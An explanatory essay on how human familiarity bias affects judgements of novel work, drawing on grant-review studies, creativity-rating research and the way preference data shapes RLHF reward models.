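# Human bias against novelty as a limit on judging unprecedented work

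## When is a judgement of something unprecedented biased?

Familiarity bias is a judge's tendency to rate familiar work higher than unfamiliar work of equal value. It matters whenever someone must judge something with little to compare it to, as when a reviewer reads a grant proposal that follows no established method or a test audience watches the pilot of a new kind of show. Companies that build language models now face the same difficulty, because they train the models partly on people's choices between two outputs.

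A novelty penalty is a fall in scores or success as work becomes more unusual, whatever the cause. It is not by itself evidence of bias, because unusual ideas may fail more often than ordinary ones, and a judge who marks them down for that reason has made no mistake. To call the judgement biased, one has to know roughly what the right score would have been, and usually nobody knows that for unprecedented work.

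### New to whom?

Psychologists who study creativity mostly use what they call the standard definition, which requires a creative product to be both original and effective. Runco and Jaeger set it out in a 2012 article that is still the most cited in its journal, according to *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* (Kim and Runco, 2026). "Effective" is used loosely to cover usefulness, fit and value, meaning how good or correct the work turns out to be.

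If a researcher added scores for originality and usefulness, an aeroplane built of cinder blocks could get a respectable total for its originality alone, and so could a reinvented wheel for its usefulness. Several researchers therefore multiply the scores, so that a zero on either makes the total zero. Kim and Runco use a weighted geometric mean, which keeps this property but avoids turning two middling scores of 0.5 into a poor 0.25, as plain multiplication does. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, adds surprise as a third factor. The two-part version is the most useful for studying bias because it separates two judgements that a rater can easily confuse. A rater who has to give one mark for "creativity" may raise a strange poem's mark because it is new and lower it because it seems bad, and neither adjustment is visible in the final number.

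Novelty also needs a reference point. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The image is new to her, although it appeared in the play about four centuries ago. Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before.

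Her distinction concerns the person who makes the work, but it also applies to the person who judges it. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, point out that work that strikes an outsider as very original may look pedestrian to someone who knows the field. So a work can be new to the judge even when similar work already exists. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, make this distinction for research proposals, using "intellectual distance" for how little a proposal overlaps with one evaluator's expertise and "novelty" for how far it departs from all existing research. A funder can reduce intellectual distance by finding a better-matched reviewer, but no reviewer has experience of something without precedent in existing research.

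### Error, risk and bias

Suppose, then, that a judge gives an unprecedented proposal a low score. One way to read the score, which Boudreau and colleagues take from the statistics of decision-making, is as the proposal's true value plus an error. If the error is random, it pushes some scores up and others down, and unfamiliar work gets more scattered scores without getting lower ones on average. A lower average needs some other explanation. It may be a risk discount, the part of the penalty that a well-informed and unbiased judge would also apply. Or it may be familiarity bias, for whatever psychological reason. (Reviewers can also have private interests, such as protecting an orthodoxy they helped to build, but those can distort a score in either direction.)

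In a hypothetical example, a proposal is worth 8 points on a ten-point scale if its untested method works, and nothing if it fails. A well-informed judge who puts the chance of success at three in four should give it 6, and the 2 missing points are the risk discount. The actual judges take off another point because the method is unfamiliar to them, and that point is familiarity bias. Each judge's score also varies by about 2 points either way, depending on attention, mood and what the judge happens to notice. The proposal competes with a conventional one that has a fair score of 5.5 and suffers no bias. Familiarity bias lowers the unconventional proposal's average score from 6 to 5, so on average it loses by half a point when it should win by half a point.

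| Judges per proposal | Average score of the unusual proposal | Typical random error in that average | Chance that the unusual proposal wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.0 | 43% |
| 4 | 5 | 1.0 | 36% |
| 16 | 5 | 0.5 | 24% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.2 | 4% |

The table assumes that the judges' random errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The random error in the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of judges, so a hundred judges will average very close to 5, but averaging does not restore the point lost to bias. Random error lets the better proposal win fairly often with a single judge, and a large panel removes that chance. Averaging also leaves the risk discount in place, so a stable low average cannot by itself show whether the judges were prudent or prejudiced.

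Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist, made the same point about insurance in a 2018 conversation that Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) excerpts. If twelve underwriters assessed the same risk, he expected, averaging would eliminate the noise and leave the bias. ("Eliminate" is generous: twelve independent assessments cut the random error by a factor of about three and a half.)

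When the true answer is known, experimenters can measure the two kinds of error separately. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, showed 63 people boxes of 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds each and asked how many there were. They then modelled the squared error of an average of *t* people's estimates as *a*/*t* + *b*, where *a* is the part that shrinks as the crowd grows and *b* is the part that stays. With errors expressed as proportions of the true number, *a* was 0.10 and *b* was 0.045, so even an endless crowd would have been off by roughly a fifth. A second group of 62 people first did twelve practice rounds and were told the right answer after each one. Their *b* was only 0.003, which suggests that feedback reduced a bias that adding more judges would not have removed.

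An experiment on judging poems, reviewed by Kaufman and Baer, points in the same direction as the one on counting asterisks, though the tasks are very different. College students with no special training rated the creativity of other students' poems. Their reliability, or how consistently they agreed, was .58 for random groups of ten and .94 for all 106 students, where 1 is perfect consistency. Yet their pooled ratings correlated at only .22 with those of poetry experts. Whether the students' ratings lacked validity, meaning that they failed to measure creativity, depends on whether the experts are the right standard. Kaufman and Baer hold that a field's experts collectively give the most valid judgement available at any given time. But they concede that the greatest advances sometimes have to wait for a new generation to recognise them, so expert judgement may be a poor standard for work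 without precedent.

Research proposals have no known correct scores against which to check evaluators' judgements. Boudreau and colleagues note that a proposal's true quality is hard to establish even after someone has carried out the research. They found that evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and they interpret this as bias. However, they say they cannot rule out that highly novel proposals really do have lower expected results.

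### What rejected work leaves behind

Such cases are hard to settle by looking at results over time, because the judges' decisions determine which results exist. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it as having to evaluate a decision system with data collected under that same system. For example, a bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid theirs.

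In research funding, the outcomes of many rejected proposals are never known, though some can be traced. According to Boudreau and colleagues, the US National Institutes of Health fund fewer than one application in six, and applicants drop the line of research after between a third and a half of rejections. At those rates, at most 100 of 600 applications would be funded. Of the 500 or so rejected, roughly 170 to 250 would be abandoned, and nobody would find out what they could have produced. The rest would continue in some form, perhaps with different money and a revised plan, but a funder would have to track them down to learn from their results.

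Wrong acceptances are therefore much easier to see than wrong rejections. A wrongly accepted project leaves a name, a budget and a final report, but a wrongly rejected one leaves no results to examine if the applicant gives up. If a panel with a strong familiarity bias reviewed its own record in good faith, it would find the bold projects it had funded that failed, but none of the successes it had prevented. It might reasonably conclude that it should be more careful. The people counting asterisks lost most of their bias because they were told the right answer every time, whereas a funding panel learns the outcome only of the proposals it funded.

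### How choices become a reward

The same problem arises in another form with language models. After training a model to predict text from a very large collection, developers usually adjust its behaviour using preference feedback, which is people's choices between outputs or ratings of them. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model first learns from a set of good example answers. Developers then give it a prompt, such as "Please suggest a drink", and collect two answers, such as coffee and tea. A human labeller picks the better one.

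A single choice is not a score. To get from many choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has some underlying reward *r* and that the probability of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The share of labellers who choose A depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With no gap, labellers split evenly. If A's reward is higher by 1, about 73 per cent choose A, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 per cent do. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these shares, so a reward has meaning only relative to the rewards of the answers it is compared with.

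Nobody observes *r* directly, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to assign numbers to answers. They adjust it to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the formula. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Usually they subtract a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, to keep it from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

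The reward model thus averages over labellers, with the same strengths and weakness that averaging had in the grant example. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23 and 37 per cent even with trained labellers, and more data helps with whatever part of that disagreement is random. But if labellers prefer familiar wording, a tendency known as typicality bias, *r* includes that preference along with everything else they like, and more data only makes the estimate of it more exact.

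The last stage of training can also amplify a small preference. Xiao and colleagues describe a case where 51 per cent of labellers prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. The rewards differ by only about 0.04, yet a system that maximised reward with no penalty for drifting would give the majority's answer every time. If the two answers were equally good and the small majority came from familiarity alone, the system would still never give the unfamiliar one. The penalty softens this result, but it does so by keeping the system close to what it was already likely to write.

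A losing answer stays in the data, unlike an abandoned research project. But the data show only that it lost, not whether it deserved to. That hardly matters for a drink, but for a research idea it might take years of work to find out.

### Systems meant to keep surprising

For most of what people ask of a language model, the loss of a few odd answers is tolerable. It becomes serious for an open-ended system, one meant to go on producing new and interesting artifacts without a fixed final goal. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a formal definition. An observer watches a system turn out a sequence of artifacts, which may be designs, proofs, strategies or anything else, and tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's prediction error on artifact *T* after seeing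 the first *t*. The system is novel to that observer if, however far ahead one looks, a still less predictable artifact comes later:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if a longer history always makes a given artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system has to satisfy both conditions. A television showing static fails because the observer soon learns its statistics and nothing new remains. A television that switches to an arbitrary new channel every so often also fails, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

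Whether a system meets the definition depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could not learn from them, while an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace could understand them but would find nothing new. A human engineering student would find them both novel and learnable. Human memory limits also matter. A person reading ever harder encyclopedia articles eventually forgets the early ones, and after that a longer history no longer helps. Value enters the formulas only through the observer's choice of what to count as a prediction error. Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority because the aim is to produce things valuable to people.

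The novelty condition makes the artifacts hard to score. It requires that, for an observer whose knowledge is fixed at some moment, less predictable artifacts are still to come. Under the learnability condition, the observer will get better at predicting them after seeing more of the sequence, but a rater who steers the system has to choose using only the history available at the time. That history contains the fewest comparisons for the most original outputs.

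Hughes and colleagues use AlphaGo as an example of open-endedness in a narrow domain. It played moves that human professionals would rarely have chosen, but it didn't need their approval because the rules of Go determine who wins. No such rules determine whether a poem or a research programme is good, so the evaluation depends on a rater's choice. A reward model trained on earlier comparisons has to extrapolate when an output is unlike any in those comparisons, and so does a person making a new comparison.

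## Why do people tend to prefer the familiar?

Judges who have little to compare a work with still form an impression of it, and that impression can improve simply because they have seen the work before. In the classic 1968 demonstration, the American social psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, some only once or twice and others as many as 25 times. The more often people had seen an item, the more favourably they tended to rate it, even though they had learned nothing more about it. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect.

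Greul, Schweisfurth and Raasch (2023), in *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?*, tested whether familiarity affects ratings of business ideas, which can be wrong in a way that liking a nonsense word cannot. They asked 210 engineers and marketing staff at a large carmaker to rate ten ideas and to say how familiar each one was. On five-point scales, each extra point of familiarity was associated with a rating 0.2 points higher, after the researchers adjusted for differences in the ideas' quality and the raters' generosity. The causation could run either way, since people may pay more attention to ideas that appeal to them. The same employees then rated one randomly chosen idea a second time, and the average rose from 2.59 to 3.57. This is a huge rise for a second look, and without a control group it is hard to know how much of it to attribute to familiarity.

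Greul and colleagues' laboratory study is more convincing. In it, 283 students read an idea about bicycles, spent a few minutes on puzzles and sums, and then rated either the same idea or another that earlier participants had judged about equally valuable. Students who had already read the idea rated it 0.44 points higher on a seven-point scale. The researchers randomised who saw which idea, so they could conclude that exposure caused the difference. It is less clear whether the difference was a bias, because a second reading may also help someone understand an idea, and they did not measure what had changed in the students' minds.

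All three studies concern ideas that were new to the person judging them, whether or not they were new to everyone else. One remedy that Greul and colleagues propose is to have a diverse group, whose members know different ideas, do the evaluation. This should help with an idea that some members already know, but it cannot help with one that resembles nothing any of them has encountered.

### Ease, typicality and unknown odds

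A leading explanation for why repetition makes things more likeable is that people find familiar things easier to take in and mistake that ease for a merit of the thing itself. Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments*, separated ease from repetition by showing people drawings of everyday objects, each preceded by an outline flashed too briefly to notice. When the outline matched the drawing, people recognised the drawing faster and liked it more. By the same logic, reviewers could mark down a research proposal merely because its unfamiliar vocabulary makes it harder to read.

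Ease also explains part of the appeal of typical things. Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues (2006), in *Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind*, had people sort patterns of dots into categories and rate how attractive they were. The closer a pattern was to the prototype, or central example, of its category, the faster people sorted it and the more attractive they found it. Speed accounted for only some of this preference, so typicality may also be attractive in itself. A work without precedent has neither advantage, since it is far from the prototype of any category the judge knows.

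People also dislike unknown odds, even when the choice is easy to understand. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each containing 100 balls, each either red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour, while the mix in the other is unknown. Many people choose the urn with the known mix when offered a prize for drawing a red ball, and choose it again when the same prize is for a black ball. No belief about the other urn explains both choices, because anyone who thinks it holds fewer than 50 red balls must also think it holds more than 50 black ones, and so should prefer it when betting on black. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

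The well-informed judge in the earlier grant example knew the odds of success. A judge who could not estimate them might lower a proposal's score more for risk. Boudreau and colleagues raise this possibility for evaluators who lack confidence in their own assessment of an unfamiliar proposal.

The direct evidence that novelty makes ideas seem risky is mixed, however. Participants in the two studies of *What Makes an Idea Risky?* rated ideas for novelty, usefulness and riskiness. Usefulness had the strongest relation to perceived risk, and also to whether people would buy or invest in a product. Someone who rejects a strange idea as too risky may mostly doubt that it would be useful.

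### The appetite for novelty

People also get bored with familiar things. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued in *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971) that liking rises with novelty and complexity and then falls, in an upside-down U. On this account, repetition can increase or reduce liking, because each encounter makes a thing less novel. A simple tune may start near the top of the curve and soon become dull, whereas a difficult piece starts beyond the top and improves as the listener gets used to it. At the carmaker, the gains from familiarity shrank as familiarity grew but did not turn into losses anywhere on the scale. So either business ideas are slow to become boring or ten unfamiliar ones are too few to reach that point.

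The industrial designer Raymond Loewy gave product designers a slogan for the top of the curve, "most advanced, yet acceptable". Hekkert, Snelders and van Wieringen (2003) used it as the title of a paper reporting three studies in which people rated consumer products for novelty, typicality and attractiveness. Neither novelty nor typicality alone correlated significantly with attractiveness. But people preferred more novel products when the researchers statistically controlled for typicality, and more typical products when they controlled for novelty. The two preferences were about equally strong.

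People like both novelty and typicality, but novel products are usually untypical, so the two preferences hide each other. If novelty and typicality had a correlation of −0.8, counted equally, and together explained 40 per cent of the differences in attractiveness, each would have a correlation of only 0.2 with attractiveness. With the other held constant, that correlation would be about 0.6. A study that finds no overall relation between novelty and liking may therefore have missed two strong preferences. Hekkert and colleagues' result also suggests that keeping a novel product recognisable as a kettle or a car, for example, can make it more acceptable. That is harder to do with a work that belongs to no existing category.

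How people respond to novelty depends largely on what they are asked to judge. In *Are Creative Ideas Novel and Useful?*, 18 judges rated the ideas of 1,500 people, and novelty generally predicted creativity scores better than usefulness did. In *Linking the Divergent and Convergent Processes of Collaborative Creativity*, the odds of attracting a vote were 1.77 times as high for highly novel ideas as for the rest. Those votes came while the groups were still generating ideas, and it is easier to approve of an unusual idea than to commit to it.

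### Does uncertainty turn people against creativity?

Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) propose in *The Bias Against Creativity*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2012, that the wish to reduce uncertainty leads people to avoid novelty they might welcome at other times. They suspected that people would not admit to disliking creativity, because almost everybody praises it. So they used both a questionnaire and an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how fast people sort words.

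In one round of the test, participants press one key for creative words such as "novel" and bad words such as "vomit", and another key for practical words such as "functional" and good words such as "sunshine". In another round, creative words share a key with good words, and practical words with bad words. If someone responds faster when creative words share a key with bad words, researchers infer that the person has more negative associations with creativity than with practicality. The score is the difference in average response time between the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of the person's response times. If the standard deviation is 300 milliseconds, a score of 0.15 means a difference of 45 milliseconds.

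Mueller and colleagues ran two experiments on uncertainty. In one, with 73 participants, they told 28 that they might receive extra pay from a random lottery, and offered the other 45 no such chance. A pilot study had confirmed that the lottery made people feel more uncertain. In the other, with 140 undergraduates, half wrote an essay arguing that every problem has only one correct solution, which was meant to make them less tolerant of uncertainty. The other half argued that every problem has more than one.

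After the test, the essay writers rated a running shoe that used nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric, which cooled the foot and reduced blisters. A separate group of 36 students had already rated the shoe as highly creative (5.82 out of 7) and highly practical (5.85). The table gives the average results. A positive bias score means that participants favoured practicality over creativity.

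| Condition | Participants | Bias on the questionnaire | Bias on the implicit test | Creativity rating of the shoe (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 28 | 0.02 | 0.15 | not rated |
| No lottery | 45 | −0.11 | −0.23 | not rated |
| "Only one correct solution" | 70 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 5.06 |
| "More than one correct solution" | 70 | 0.22 | −0.16 | 5.76 |

Both manipulations changed the implicit scores but had no significant effect on what people openly reported. The lottery shifted the implicit score by about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is a lot for such a mild intervention. Swift writes in *We already knew there's a bias against creativity* that even people who claimed to want creative ideas associated them with words like "poison" and "agony". But those were the test's stock examples of bad words, and in the groups without the added uncertainty, the association favoured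 creativity. The score is also relative, so the lottery might have made practicality more attractive without making creativity less so.

The paper's subtitle says that people "reject" creative ideas, which goes further than the data. Nobody in either experiment had to accept or reject anything, and even the lower rating of the shoe, 5.06, is well above the middle of the scale. Participants rated no ordinary idea for comparison, so the one-solution essay may have made them harsher about ideas in general. Implicit bias also explained little of the difference in ratings. The essay lowered the rating by an estimated 0.64 points, and by 0.56 after the researchers took implicit bias into account, so only about an eighth of the effect seems to have come through that bias.

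Lee, Chang and Choi (2017), in *Why Reject Creative Ideas?*, tested the same theory with a different method on 192 students in South Korea. They showed each student a frightening film scene, a news report on child abuse or a lively wedding scene, to induce fear, anger or happiness. They reasoned that fear makes people feel uncertain, whereas anger and happiness both come with a sense of certainty. Students who had watched the frightening scene showed more implicit bias against creativity than the others, and this bias led them to rate two ideas as less creative. Their stated attitudes showed no such effect. Since anger is as unpleasant as fear, a bad mood alone does not explain the result. But the study had no neutral film, so fear may have increased the bias or anger and happiness may have reduced it. The study also does not show whether the lottery and essay experiments would give the same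 results again.

The wider dispute about implicit tests mostly concerns race, where scores have often predicted behaviour only weakly. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, pooled nearly 500 studies and found that researchers could change implicit scores, but found no evidence that this changed behaviour. If the same is true of creativity, the essay itself may have lowered the rating of the shoe, with the implicit score as a by-product rather than a cause.

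### When judges miss the novelty

Ideas can also suffer because judges fail to notice how original they are. Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007), in *Idea evaluation*, call this a "so what" bias. They had 181 undergraduates play an advertising manager and read the emails of six fictional teams. Three teams were planning a campaign for a health club and three were selling spring-break holidays. Each set included one idea of low, one of medium and one of high originality, as a panel of three psychologists had confirmed beforehand. The researchers set the correct ratings at 1.5, 3 and 4.5 on a five-point scale and measured how far the students' ratings were from these.

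The students' ratings were off by an average of 0.91 points for the unoriginal ideas, 0.83 for the middling ones and 1.23 for the highly original ones, which they tended to underrate. Some of this comes from the scale, because an idea with a correct score of 4.5 can't be overrated by much, and a cautious student who gives everything a 3 will be wrong at both ends. But such caution would produce equally large errors for the unoriginal ideas, so it does not explain why the students rated the original ones less accurately.

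The ratings treated as correct may have been wrong. As an example of high originality, Licuanan and colleagues print an email exchange in which the team plans discounts for people who bring a friend and points that members can exchange for gift certificates in the club's shop. A student who rated that exchange a 3 may have been right.

Still, the researchers could make the errors smaller or larger without changing the ideas. When the emails contained no distractions, students who first wrote a short report on the idea's originality misjudged the highly original ideas by an average of 0.91 points, compared with 1.29 in the other conditions. The largest average error, 1.70, came from untrained students who had written about the team's overall performance after reading emails full of extra people and office business. Each combination of conditions had only 14 to 16 students, so the figures are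 imprecise. But they fit the researchers' explanation that people overlook what is original about an idea unless something prompts them to look for it. The students were rating originality, not value, so they could still have judged the ideas' quality fairly. Even then, an organisation that wants novel work would lose some of it if its judges mistook it for ordinary work.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

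Judges who recognise that an idea is new may still disagree about its value. Johnson and Proudfoot studied this disagreement in *Greater Variability in Judgements of the Value of Novel Ideas* (2024), using business pitches, films, abstract art, sandwiches and investment decisions, according to Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas*. The pitches came from 12 seasons of *Shark Tank*, a television show in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. Participants rated the novelty of 1,088 pitches, and other participants then rated the value of the 250 most novel and the 250 least novel, according to the University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas*.

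Misirlisoy reports in *Why New Ideas Are Always Controversial* that 1,927 people rated the pitches for novelty and 1,000 rated them for value, and that the value ratings of the novel pitches were 7.28 per cent more variable. If that refers to the standard deviation, a spread of 1.50 points for an ordinary pitch would rise to about 1.61 for a novel one, a difference few people would notice on a single pitch. Johnson told Swift that the average effect size across the studies was 0.63, which means that about three quarters of highly novel ideas would draw more disagreement than the average ordinary one. Both figures can be right if ordinary ideas differ little in how much disagreement they cause.

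In 523 audience evaluations of films at the Sundance festival, opinions also varied more widely on the more novel films. The sandwich study suggests why. People in the hospitality trade judged how well 40 sandwiches would sell, and disagreed more about the unusual ones. Others, who were asked to imagine a restaurant that specialised in sandwiches nobody had tried before, disagreed more about the conventional ones. Disagreement therefore depended on how well a sandwich fitted the setting in which people judged it. Johnson and Proudfoot argue that without a shared standard of comparison, people fall back on their own knowledge and tastes, which differ.

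People may hold wide disagreement about an idea against it, even if its average score is no lower. According to Misirlisoy, researchers showed 401 investors a graph of how experts and colleagues had supposedly rated a product. The average rating was always the same, but some investors saw ratings that agreed closely and others saw ratings that were widely spread. Investors were 18 per cent more likely to invest if the ratings agreed, and they took disagreement as a sign of risk. A group could therefore penalise novelty even if none of its members did so individually. Novelty may also lower the average score, since Johnson told Swift that people rated novel ideas as slightly less useful on average.

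### From ratings to real decisions

Hardly any participants in these experiments had to live with the consequences of their ratings, whereas a manager who backs an idea has to spend money on it and may have to explain its failure. This difference could change how people weigh novelty. *Evaluating Creativity* (2022) found that participants who scored higher on openness to experience put more emphasis on novelty when they rated answers to a laboratory task (thinking of alternative uses for an object), but more emphasis on usefulness when they rated projects. An experimenter who used only the laboratory task might wrongly conclude that open-minded people also favour novelty when they choose projects.

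Mueller and colleagues suggest that institutions may create a bias against creativity when they ask gatekeepers for the single best idea, much as the one-solution essay did. This seems plausible, and a grant panel that has to rank proposals is in roughly that position. However, the participants in Mueller's studies didn't have to choose anything. Greul and colleagues did study people who evaluate ideas for a living, but only the students took part in the study that isolated the effect of exposure.

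Real decisions also involve ideas that may deserve their low scores. *The Originality Ostrich Effect* reports studies with 7,940 participants in which people expected to produce better ideas by aiming for novelty, but others rated the resulting ideas as worse. The raters may have preferred the familiar, or trying to be original may have made the ideas worse. Greul and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing reactions to the same idea with and without earlier exposure, and Mueller and colleagues by having everyone rate the same shoe. Differences of 0.4 and 0.7 points on a seven-point scale could easily decide a close funding competition. But a funding panel never sees two proposals that differ only in familiarity, so it is much harder to tell how many of its rejections come from the same causes.

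## How well do expert panels judge creative work?

Funding panels seldom find out how good their judgement is. Psychologists know more about panels that judge simpler things, such as children's collages or poems written in ten minutes, because they can have dozens of people rate the same works and compare the results. Many use the consensual assessment technique, which the American psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. It avoids the argument over how to define creativity by leaving the definition to the judges. A work counts as creative to the extent that people who know the field, each judging alone, agree that it is.

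### From collages to creativity scores

Researchers give a group of people the same task, such as making a collage from identical materials. Judges with experience in the field then rate the results. Under the guidelines described in *A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019), the judges work independently, without training or a definition of creativity. Each sees the works in a different random order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones. They rate the works against one another rather than against the masterpieces of the field. When researchers use a task for the first time, they also ask the judges to rate technical skill and aesthetic appeal, to check that the judges aren't simply calling skilful or pretty work creative. The researchers then calculate how well the judges agree. If the reliability is high enough, usually at least .70, each work's average rating becomes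 its creativity score.

The instructions to judges can be very short. In the study of students' poems mentioned earlier, *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), judges read the poems once and sorted them into low, medium and high. They then reread them and rated each from 1 to 6, using all six levels about equally often, and didn't have to explain their ratings.

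Judges on expert panels usually agree enough for their ratings to be considered reliable. According to Kaufman and colleagues, panel reliabilities typically exceed .70 and often reach the .90s. When three groups judged collages by 22 girls in one of Amabile's first studies, reliability ranged from .73 for psychologists to .88 for art teachers. But some panels fall below .70. *A CAT with Caveats* reports reliabilities of .56 for T-shirt designs and .69 for a typography task, although the judges were graphic design experts.

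### What agreement can hide

The reliability of a panel depends on how closely its members agree and on how many members it has. If the ratings of any two judges have an average correlation of *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* judges as

$$R = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If ten judges' ratings have an average pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average rating has a reliability of 3/3.7, or 0.81. The average therefore looks dependable even though any two judges agree only modestly.

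The reason is that each judge's ratings combine a part that all the judges share with a personal part. When *r* is 0.3, the shared part accounts for 0.3 of the variation and the personal part for 0.7. Averaging ten judges' ratings shrinks the personal part to 0.07 and leaves the shared part at 0.3. Reliability is the shared part's fraction of the remaining variation, 0.3 out of 0.37.

The calculation is the same whether the shared part consists of the works' creativity, a liking for works that look familiar, or a mixture of the two. The table shows the results for different mixtures, assuming for simplicity that a work's creativity and familiarity are unrelated.

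| What the judges share (0.3 in all) | Reliability, 10 judges | Correlation with true creativity, 10 judges | Reliability, 100 judges | Correlation with true creativity, 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity only | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Creativity 0.2, familiarity 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Creativity 0.1, familiarity 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Familiarity only | 0.81 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |

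Every row has the same reliability, so a researcher who knows only how well the judges agree cannot tell which row describes the panel. Adding ninety judges raises the reliability to 0.98 even if the panel is measuring only familiarity. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that expert judges may apply inappropriate standards or have a biased agenda, even when high agreement shows that their ratings aren't random.

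### Poets, novelists and students

Comparing two groups of judges can at least reveal standards that one group has and the other lacks. In the poetry study, ten published poets served as the experts, and both they and the students rated about 205 short science-fiction poems. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of only .22. Random error cannot explain this, because both averages were quite reliable (.83 for the poets and .94 for the students), and correcting for the remaining error would raise the correlation only to about .24. The students therefore shared a standard that had little to do with the poets'.

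The poets were also harsher, with an average rating of 3.09 against the students' 4.47. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that they were used to reading better poems. (The difference deserves some caution, since the highest average reported for the students is 6.88 on a scale that ended at 6.)

Students came much closer to the experts on fiction than on poems. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) had ten writers and 106 students rate 203 stories, each also written in ten minutes, and the two groups' ratings correlated at .71. Yet the students agreed with one another slightly less about the stories than about the poems. The reliability for ten students was .53 for stories and .58 for poems, which means an average correlation between two students of only .10 to .12. Agreement among the students therefore did not indicate how closely they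 matched the experts.

Kaufman, Baer and Cole suggest that the students did better on stories because more people read fiction than poetry. This is plausible, but comparing two genres can't establish it. Neither study shows that the students disliked unfamiliar poems. To test that, a study would have to measure how unusual each poem was and check whether the students marked the unusual ones down more than the poets did. The poets might themselves have favoured poems like those other poets were writing, because these were familiar.

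### How much expertise is enough?

Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers would like to know whether people with some experience could replace them. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013) had 41 English teachers, trainee teachers and students doing creativity research rate stories that professional writers and ordinary students also rated. The average ratings of these 41 people had a correlation of .89 with those of the professional writers, compared with .72 for all 106 ordinary students. For random groups of ten ordinary students, the correlation averaged .56 and was .22 for one group.

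The results were less encouraging for mousetraps. Fifteen professional engineers, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students rated pictures of five designs. The engineering students' ratings of overall creativity correlated at .52 with the engineers' ratings but at .96 with the psychology students' ratings. After a year or less of engineering school, they still seem to have judged the designs much as people with no engineering training did.

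The groups differed most over what Kaufman and colleagues call "genesis", meaning how far a mousetrap design opens up new perspectives on the problem. The engineering students' ratings of genesis had a correlation of only .02 with the engineers', compared with .78 for effectiveness and .71 for novelty. Yet each side was consistent about genesis. The engineers' ratings had a reliability of .85, and the two student groups' ratings had a correlation of .92 with each other.

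These correlations are based on only five mousetraps, so they are too imprecise to show that only experts can see where an idea might lead. The true value behind the .52, for example, could plausibly be anything from about −0.7 to almost 1. The study also does not show that the engineers were right, because whether a design opens up new possibilities depends partly on what later designers do with it, and the study did not track that.

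Brief training can make outsiders agree with experts, at least on simple tasks. Kaufman, Baer and Cole describe a small study in which five people with backgrounds in psychology practised before they rated 20 drawings. Their ratings then correlated at .87 and .90 with those of five artists. The people who counted asterisks also improved with practice, but they had learned the right answers, whereas judges who train on experts' ratings learn the experts' opinions and any bias in them.

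### Who can say that the experts are wrong?

Cseh and Jeffries object mainly to how inconsistently researchers apply the technique. Studies have used from two to more than a hundred judges, and rating scales of three to ten points. In one data set, each judge seems to have made 3,564 ratings, far too many to compare all the responses with one another. Some researchers tell judges to ignore technical skill, others ask for a separate rating of it, and others do not mention it.

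If one judge always scores two points higher than another, they agree about which works are better but disagree about how good each work is. Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic, measures only the first kind of agreement. Large panels can also reach its threshold of 0.70 with weaker correlations between judges. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two judges need an average correlation of 0.54 to reach it, ten need 0.19 and 106 need only 0.02.

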